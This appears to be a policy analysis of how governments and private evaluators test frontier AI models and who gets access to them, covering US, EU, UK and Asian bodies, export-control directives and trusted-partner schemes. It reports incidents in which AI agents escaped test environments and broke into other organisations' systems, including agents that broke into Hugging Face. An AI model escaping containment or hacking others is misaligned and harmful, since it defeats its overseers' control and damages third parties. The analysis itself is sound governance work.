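
Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might teach attackers something. The reason for hiding the procedure is less clear. The secrecy also makes the American review nearly useless to other governments, which cannot rely on a result without knowing what the NSA measured or what threshold it set.

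The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal would probably catch some errors but take extra time. It would do less to reassure foreigners, because the suggested centres work under contract to the US Defense Department.

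### The White House Accord

A run of incidents that summer raised a different problem. In several cases AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

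- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the accord's six signatories. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies would be "policing each other".

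The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force with 120 days to recommend what the government should do about advanced AI, and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets it out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls |
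| 31 January 2027 | Bring a basic set of internal rules for the technical controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the board's independent committee meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to check the company's controls. Under the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the auditor and the internal team "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could produce reports on six companies that cannot be compared.

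The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this design. Companies can change their methods as models change and choose an auditor without the government having to license one. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might punish a company that broke them. That threat is real but limited, because a company that promises to hire an auditor can keep its promise by hiring a lenient one. The institute, which generally favours light regulation, concedes that the commitment leaves unclear when the government may intervene and with what tools.

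Sanger is more sceptical. He notes that President Biden obtained similar pledges in 2023 and that, by the companies' own account, their warning systems have failed since then. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that officials knew even then that voluntary promises would not be enough. Sanger does credit the new accord with one advance, the companies' commitment to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle.

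### The European Union: compulsory powers, so far used to ask questions

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

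A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed it. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, describes testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. This goes somewhat further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The requirement for outside evaluators is in the code, which excuses developers that looked for qualified ones and could not find any. A company that has not signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough.

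The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties in stages. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, and a company that supplies false or incomplete answers risks a fine. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if those answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. Article 93 then allows the Commission to order the restriction or withdrawal already described. Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% rate that Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) gives as the Act's top fine is for prohibited uses of AI.

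In 2026 the EU amended the Act with an "omnibus" law meant to simplify its digital rules. The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change frontier developers' duties or the date enforcement starts. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole authority over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can therefore supervise a chatbot as well as the model it runs on. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

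The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. Its August requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, a second set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

Attention then shifted to the summer's incidents. In the most serious one, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and on 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission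 lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* prematurely called the Commission's autumn inquiries an investigation. In November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step. The article does raise a serious legal doubt, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and these agents escaped during testing. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On this reading, the AI Office gains authority once the damage has begun, and a company might well contest even that in court.

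The European system is still demanding compared with the American one. After the same incidents, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for developers, including notifying the government, but all ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The United Kingdom: access without legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the right to demand access to a model, see a developer's documents or delay a release. It tests the models that companies agree to share, often before release, and reports to the company and to ministers. It also publishes some of its findings.

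Despite this, the institute has had better access to models than the European Commission, which has legal powers. In May 2026 it was the only European authority that had tested Mythos Preview, while the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Commission's enforcement powers were then three months away, but it suggests that developers value a tester's skill and discretion. Many of the institute's technical staff came from the industry, it can tell a company something useful about its model, and a company that cooperates does not risk a fine.

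Sanger calls the British institute far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart. The British institute's power rests entirely on its reputation. A developer can stop cooperating at any time, and its home government can ask it to withhold a model from Britain, as the US government has done. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Without such rules, the institute has no recourse if a company refuses to cooperate.

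### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute mainly writes guidance on how to evaluate and attack models. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no penalties.

South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, must assess and reduce risks over the system's life and send the results to the science ministry if the system meets further criteria. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the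 first year. The country's AI Safety Institute, part of a state research centre, does research and testing but does not issue licences.

Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. The centre has no power over developers, and the government relies on voluntary testing tools that companies can run themselves.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The official term is "filing", but a service cannot lawfully open until the regulator accepts it. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions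 and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

Most of these questions concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. A model could pass while being very good at writing exploits, so China's veto offers little evidence on how a veto over dangerous capabilities would work. It also does not protect other countries, because the rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers does not have to file.

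The table compares the main bodies. The American order has its own row because the NSA, not CAISI, designates the models it covers.

| Body | Legal basis | Access | When | Version tested | Who sees the results | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI | Commerce Department mandate and company agreements | Voluntary | Before and after release | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Developer and federal agencies | No |
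| US: NSA-led review | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Unpublished | Federal agencies; developers "as appropriate" | No, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| EU: AI Office | AI Act | Compulsory | Mainly once the model is on the market | Any, up to the full weights | AI Office and developer | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
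| UK: AI Security Institute | None of its own | Voluntary | Often before release | As agreed | Developer and ministers; some findings public | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Voluntary | No fixed time | As agreed | Developer and institute | No |
| South Korea: science ministry and institute | AI Basic Act | Developer must report; ministry can investigate | Over the system's life | Mostly the developer's own results | Ministry | The ministry can order a violation to stop |
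| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation | Voluntary | No fixed time | As agreed | Developer and institute | No |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | 2023 rules on generative AI | Compulsory | Before public launch | The service as the public will use it | Regulator, which publishes a list of accepted services | Yes |

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private organisations do much of the testing that governments cannot do or have not asked for. Evaluators test models, as METR and SecureBio did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures, so an auditor can truthfully report that a developer ran every test it promised, even if those tests were too easy.

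In autumn 2026 two developers gave outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', comparing them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

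METR's embedded access at Anthropic may be the most useful that anyone outside the companies has had. An embedded evaluator can see incidents during training and models that the company uses internally and may never release. A government tester who receives a nearly finished model for a month sees neither. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, so it lacks the authority of a bank examiner. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot make them leave.

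The accord's auditors share this weakness, and each company also picks its auditor and, presumably, pays it. The reports go to the company's board, and officials have no stated right to read them. Europe has one way to give such private work more force. Its AI Office can require a developer to say which outsiders tested a model and what they found. If the office appointed its own experts, they would work under its authority rather than at the developer's invitation.

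### Whether the tester should be able to block a release

One proposal lies between the voluntary American system and Chinese-style permission. The law would require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release, but a bad result would not by itself block the release. In June, OpenAI called for binding national rules, including mandatory testing by CAISI and independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Mandatory testing would stop companies from opting out, but it would leave open what happens when a model does badly.

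Supporters of a veto compare AI with other dangerous products. Sanger observes that drug companies do not approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. A developer that has spent heavily on a model also has strong reasons to read an ambiguous result favourably. Anthropic released Fable 5 after admitting that its judgement on the model and new biological weapons was less clear than for earlier models. If nobody can act on the results of a test, the developer can release the model after testing, whatever the results.

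The first argument against a veto is that the evidence behind it would be weak. Medicines regulators decide whether a drug works for a stated disease using types of trial that have existed for decades, but nobody has agreed what score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous to sell. The British institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended system, and Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak. A cautious official relying on such evidence would block some harmless models, including ones people wanted to use to repair software. A government could also abuse a veto to delay a company that had annoyed it, and the company would struggle to challenge the decision if the threshold were classified, as the NSA's is.

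Testing could also suffer if the results could keep a product off sale, because developers would have less reason to cooperate. They now hand over models with the safeguards removed and help testers draw out the models' full capabilities. Compulsory access would solve only part of this problem, since a law that forces a company to deliver a model can hardly make its engineers volunteer their best ideas for getting it to misbehave.

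These objections apply mostly to giving the testers a veto. They are weaker against a separate authority that receives the results and can stop a model for published reasons, with a right of appeal. The EU has roughly this arrangement, although the AI Office and the authority that orders a withdrawal are both parts of the Commission. The United States has also separated testing from the power to stop a model, but without planning it. CAISI cannot block anything, but in June the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within days, under a law written for other purposes and in a letter that the public could not read. The US government can therefore already stop models, and the remaining choice is whether it must follow known rules when it does.

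When a government should use that power depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the government can usually wait for the test results and act afterwards. But if the developer is about to publish the weights, the government has to act before publication, because the weights can't be recalled. In that case, a short compulsory pause, long enough to finish the tests and decide, makes much more sense than a general licence for every new model.

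Even a well-designed veto over releases would not cover the summer's worst incident, in which the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when no release was being decided. To catch that kind of failure, an authority would need to know what a developer's models are doing inside the company. So far, only a few invited evaluators can see this.

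## Bilateral arrangements that decide who receives a model and in what order

METR's staff can look inside Anthropic because Anthropic lets them, and most government testers depend on the same kind of permission. Market law determines whether a company may sell a model in a country, but it rarely requires the company to offer one there. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, apparently without breaking any British or European law. Who gets a model, and when, depends on access arrangements, the understandings under which governments, firms or users may use or test a model. Most are private contracts, confidential letters or diplomatic promises.

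Commercial access lets a customer use a model, as when a bank uses Mythos 5 to search its software for flaws. Access for testing lets an evaluator find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, often before anyone can buy it. A country may have either without the other. In July 2026 any European firm could buy Fable 5, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still waiting for Mythos 5.

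*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds another group, defenders who use a model to repair their own systems. ENISA belongs partly to this group because it sought Mythos through Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic supplies its strongest models to organisations that protect important software. This would give ENISA access as a customer, although an agency that uses a model for months will learn a good deal about its abilities.

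The order in which people receive such a model matters because the model finds flaws in widely used software. Those who receive it first can repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model.

### What governments have promised one another

The American and British institutes announced an early agreement on access on 2 April 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they promised to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. That August, the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to work with the British institute on its feedback to the companies, according to Jackson (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Later that year, the two institutes published joint tests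 of an upgraded version of that model and of OpenAI's o1.

One weakness of the memorandum was that neither government owned the models, so each institute could share only what a developer had agreed to let it share. The agreement is now mostly of historical interest. Both institutes have new names and focus more on national security, and press accounts of the dispute over British testing in 2026 do not mention the agreement.

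The United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain on 18 September 2025, then similar ones with Japan and South Korea in late October. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other subjects such as quantum computing. Each calls for CAISI to work with the partner's institute on measurement, standards and a better understanding of the most advanced models. None promises that the partner will receive a model, or receive it by a certain date.

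The British deal was also tied to progress on a wider trade agreement, and the US government suspended work on it in December 2025 during a trade dispute. The Japanese and Korean deals appear to remain in place, but Japanese and Korean citizens still lost access when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure supplies of the critical minerals, chips and other inputs used to build AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article. They signed while the American restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, and signing did not give them access to the models.

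President Trump has since tried to upgrade the alliance, which includes the EU. On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition from Europe. This may be partly because the European Commission had insisted in July that it would not negotiate over its legislation in its technology talks with the United States.

### Anthropic chooses its partners

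In April 2026, before any government intervened, Anthropic alone decided who could have Mythos Preview. As the model's owner, it was legally free to choose its customers. It picked a small group of partners for Project Glasswing and let Britain's institute test the model. On 2 June it announced that it would extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

The EU had to negotiate. RUSI suggests one reason is that developers are reluctant to give models to the AI Office because it also regulates them. The EU could not yet enforce its legal powers.

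Accounts conflict on how far the talks had got by June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* states that the EU negotiated an agreement in early June to give ENISA access to Mythos 5. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, published on 17 June, describes only talks. The second account fits later events better, because on 1 July the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was still looking forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic, and ENISA got the model only in September.

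Regnier added that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. A rival supplier was probably the best remedy available to the EU at that point, but it soon became clear that this remedy is less useful if the same government can stop both suppliers.

### The directive of 12 June

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Its licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

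A person close to Anthropic told reporters that government officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and the British institute among those who spent thousands of hours in all attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. If officials did approve the model, passing the test gave the company no lasting permission to sell it, because another office could reverse the decision within days.

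Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to limit chip sales to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but this one was unprecedented in breadth. According to lawyers at Mayer Brown, he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

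Both powers apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that there was one, because customers never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law does not yet cover it.

The department also treated foreigners' use of the model inside the United States as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this holds only if using the model "releases" its technology, and that the bureau decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

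The department's best answer is that a rival can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Enough access might therefore give away the technology itself. The Harvard essay replies that skilled people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing the code. The comparison is good, although distillation may be the more serious leak, since Anthropic has repeatedly complained that foreign laboratories do it. Lawfare, an American legal publication, by contrast found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face.

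Testers have a weaker legal position than customers. According to the Harvard essay, access to the weights probably does release technology, so a foreign authority that wants the most thorough examination has to ask for what American export law most clearly covers. If the AI Office demanded the weights of an American model, an American order could forbid the developer from handing them over.

The June directive made no exception for testing bodies. Export rules count organisations outside the United States as foreign, so the British institute would presumably have needed a licence to continue its work on Fable 5. It had already finished a round of testing. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before their release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

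People who lost access to the models could do little about it. Businesses could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to check for company tools that still called the restricted models in the background. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported Regnier's statement that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", but the EU had no obvious claim under treaties on services. In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress questioned the use of export controls.

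The only party to sue the department was an American customer with employees in Canada, which argued on 23 June that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the restriction a week later, so a judge had little time to decide whether using a model is an export.

### The trusted partner idea and the June settlement

While the models were off, Lutnick discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with European diplomats at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The scheme would give close American allies privileged access to the newest models, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report of 16 June.

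The next day Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the leaders and the heads of the AI companies that Europe and America both had an interest in letting their citizens and businesses use the best models safely. RUSI reports that the participants did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusions. According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for an American-led coalition that would set binding rules, including on access.

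Lutnick then gave trusted American partners access first. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to his letter, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, so a French engineer at one of the chosen American companies could use Mythos 5, but a French company could not.

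OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners. The government had requested this but had not issued an export order. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening, so it would have needed considerable confidence to refuse.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

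Anthropic also offered designated American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and promised staff and computing power to help with testing. Some of this continued earlier work, but after the government cut off customers, its own testers ended up with better access.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned at first only to approved American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the US government to extend it to more of its domestic and foreign Glasswing partners. Foreigners could again buy Fable 5, the guarded version, but their access to Mythos 5, the unguarded one, depended on negotiations between Anthropic and the US government.

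### Britain loses its place and regains it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the British institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added, however, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

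On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had sought a broader restriction, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day. The report came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

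The request concerned access for testing and did not stop British customers from buying anything. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity and has no power to license a model. Nobody has reported a legal basis for the request, but the office had little need of one, because OpenAI had already accepted one staggered release and the commerce secretary had kept the right to bring back June's controls on Anthropic. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

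A senior American official explained that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the launch of Fable 5 in June, because both American and British testers had worked on the model in the weeks before. The policy may always have been that American agencies went first, but if so, nobody had enforced it strictly. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the request as a change of policy.

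Britain had no law it could invoke, so it lobbied. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who was in New York that week presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up global principles for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The lobbying worked within three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed this in a speech the next day. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying. But according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought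 ministers and technology executives together.

How much access Britain recovered is less certain than the headlines suggest. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the public evidence comes mainly from the *Telegraph* and a British minister. Narayan named one model that his institute was testing, Gemini 4 Argon. Google makes that model, and the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test is little evidence that Britain regained access to those two companies' models. Narayan did not say whether Britain would get Mythos 5.1. The reversal removed only an American objection, and each company can still decide what to share.

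Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Who counts as a trusted partner

American officials and companies have used "trusted partner" or similar terms for several overlapping groups, with different people doing the choosing.

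| Group | Who chooses | Members | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government since June | Organisations in many countries that defend important software | Use of Mythos models |
| Annex to the letter of 26 June | The commerce secretary | More than 100 American institutions | Use of Mythos 5 while other customers needed a licence |
| Partners under the June executive order | The developer and the government together | Not published | Use of a covered model before its public release |
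| The scheme raised at the G7 | Presumably the US government | Close allies, not named | Privileged access to the newest models |

The annex lost its legal purpose when Lutnick lifted the controls, and the G7 scheme has not become a published agreement. The executive order's group now matters most. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America and reported widespread confusion about it. The government has not published the framework, so a European electricity company cannot easily tell whether it is eligible, whom to ask, or what would rule it out.

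A Semafor report suggests that close links to China might disqualify a partner. According to the report, American officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners with such links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If these links count, officials could say so and define them, so that an Asian or European company with a Chinese supplier would know whether it could be disqualified.

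It is also unclear whether foreign testing bodies would qualify for early access. The executive order describes partners that would use early access to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the annex listed American institutions. Britain's institute instead examines models so that others can judge their risks. A government could be a trusted ally in Lutnick's sense without its testers having any right to a model before release.

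### Whether American agencies should go first

The American case for receiving models first is strongest for models that are good at breaking into computers. With a few weeks' head start, government agencies and power companies can find and repair flaws before anyone else can exploit them. Each additional organisation that holds the model increases the risk of theft, and a foreign government might use it for espionage. Mint, an Indian newspaper, suggests that the September request could reflect concern about giving foreign governments powerful models before American authorities have assessed them.

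According to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, American officials have turned to controlling the models themselves partly because controls on chip exports have not stopped China from training capable ones. She doubts that a complete ban on access by foreigners can work, and notes that China has reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway.

This case supports a short delay much better than an indefinite one. The executive order caps the government's exclusive period at 30 days, whereas no report of the September request mentions a time limit. The case is also stronger for delaying commercial access than for delaying testing. A small group of vetted British specialists poses less risk than a large number of customers and may notice something the Americans missed. The two countries' hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so an American agency that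 wants secure systems at home has some reason to want British help.

The EU also worries that the US government might demand changes to European law in exchange for access. When an EU delegation visited the United States around the start of July to plan a dialogue on models, chips and cybersecurity, Regnier said that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This position has a drawback, because the AI Act is probably what American officials would most like to discuss. But an exemption for one model would invite the same demand for the next, and European regulators would lose the power to judge American products independently.

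A government that refuses to trade away its legislation can still bargain with other things. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, the investor Judith Dada proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the AI supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes specialised memory, and Japan makes much of the other equipment. Dada also proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 20% within five years, partly by letting American companies build data centres in return for firm access agreements.

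European researchers disagree about whether to rely on such bargains. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe must build its own capable models because American ones can disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Judging by what happened in June, the threats matter more than the contracts. A contract with Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe because the company had to obey the US government, so Europe would have needed a commitment from that government.

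Other governments have asked mainly for predictability. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wants partners to take part in the process and apply similar standards, so that controls are not just imposed on them. The Commission concedes in its action plan of 7 July that opaque processes often determine access to frontier AI, as Sevenard and Cook (2026) point out in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI. Such a group would be useful if it could secure advance notice and a continuing exemption for official testers, because partners who are only consulted could still suddenly lose access to a model.

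### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI accepts that vetting users and releasing a model in stages can be sensible, but it objects mainly to how governments and companies are setting the tiers of access. Its first concern is fragmentation, because every developer and government sets its own tiers and nobody has agreed what counts as adequate access for an evaluator. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. An evaluator may therefore get thorough access to one company's model and only superficial access to another's, and a reader of the two reports might not notice the difference.

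Exclusion affects everyone outside the United States. RUSI expects it to encourage countries to build their own models or adopt open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can shape a company's products when the company has to negotiate alone. Giving the government early access also helps a developer win public contracts, so the developer has a reason to agree. A company could cite a common standard when refusing an unreasonable demand, though the standard would not remove the pressure.

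The best reply is that nobody yet knows enough to write such a standard. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when safe flight was still decades of regulation and research away. On this view, the American framework mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, and keeping that private makes sense. Informal arrangements can also be corrected quickly. Fable 5 was back in 19 days, ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, and the American objection facing Britain's testers was lifted within weeks.

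The reply is persuasive about technical thresholds, which would probably need rewriting with every generation of models, but much weaker on procedure. The US government does not have to understand how a model works to publish who decides on access, how long a review may last and how an excluded party can appeal. The quick corrections also depended on influence. Britain has the best-funded testing body of its kind and a prime minister who could raise the matter with the president. Kenya, which belongs to the same international testing network, would have had much less to bargain with.

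The evidence for capture is weaker, but the companies' behaviour did change. In June, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive on the day it arrived and called for a transparent process under statute. In September, the White House asked Anthropic to withhold models from a foreign tester it had worked with for years, and the company declined to comment to Politico.

Exclusion may weaken the control that American officials are trying to keep. A foreign ministry that fears another sudden cut-off can download a somewhat weaker Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where the commerce secretary cannot cut off access with a letter.

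## How one authority comes to accept another's evaluation

Most governments cannot count on receiving every new frontier model, and few employ people who could test one properly. They will often have to rely on somebody else's tests for evidence about a model's dangers. Governments already do this for aircraft, medicines and many other products, usually under a written agreement. How much control a government gives up depends on what it agrees to accept.

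### Four things a state can recognise

The imaginary Canadian law banned the sale of any frontier model until a Canadian laboratory had tested it, and ignored tests done abroad. Suppose Canada drops the second rule and wants to rely on work done in Britain. It has four options, starting with the one that requires the least trust:

1. Canada accepts British test data. British testers send their measurements, such as how often a model wrote a working exploit, and Canadian officials decide what the numbers mean under Canadian law.
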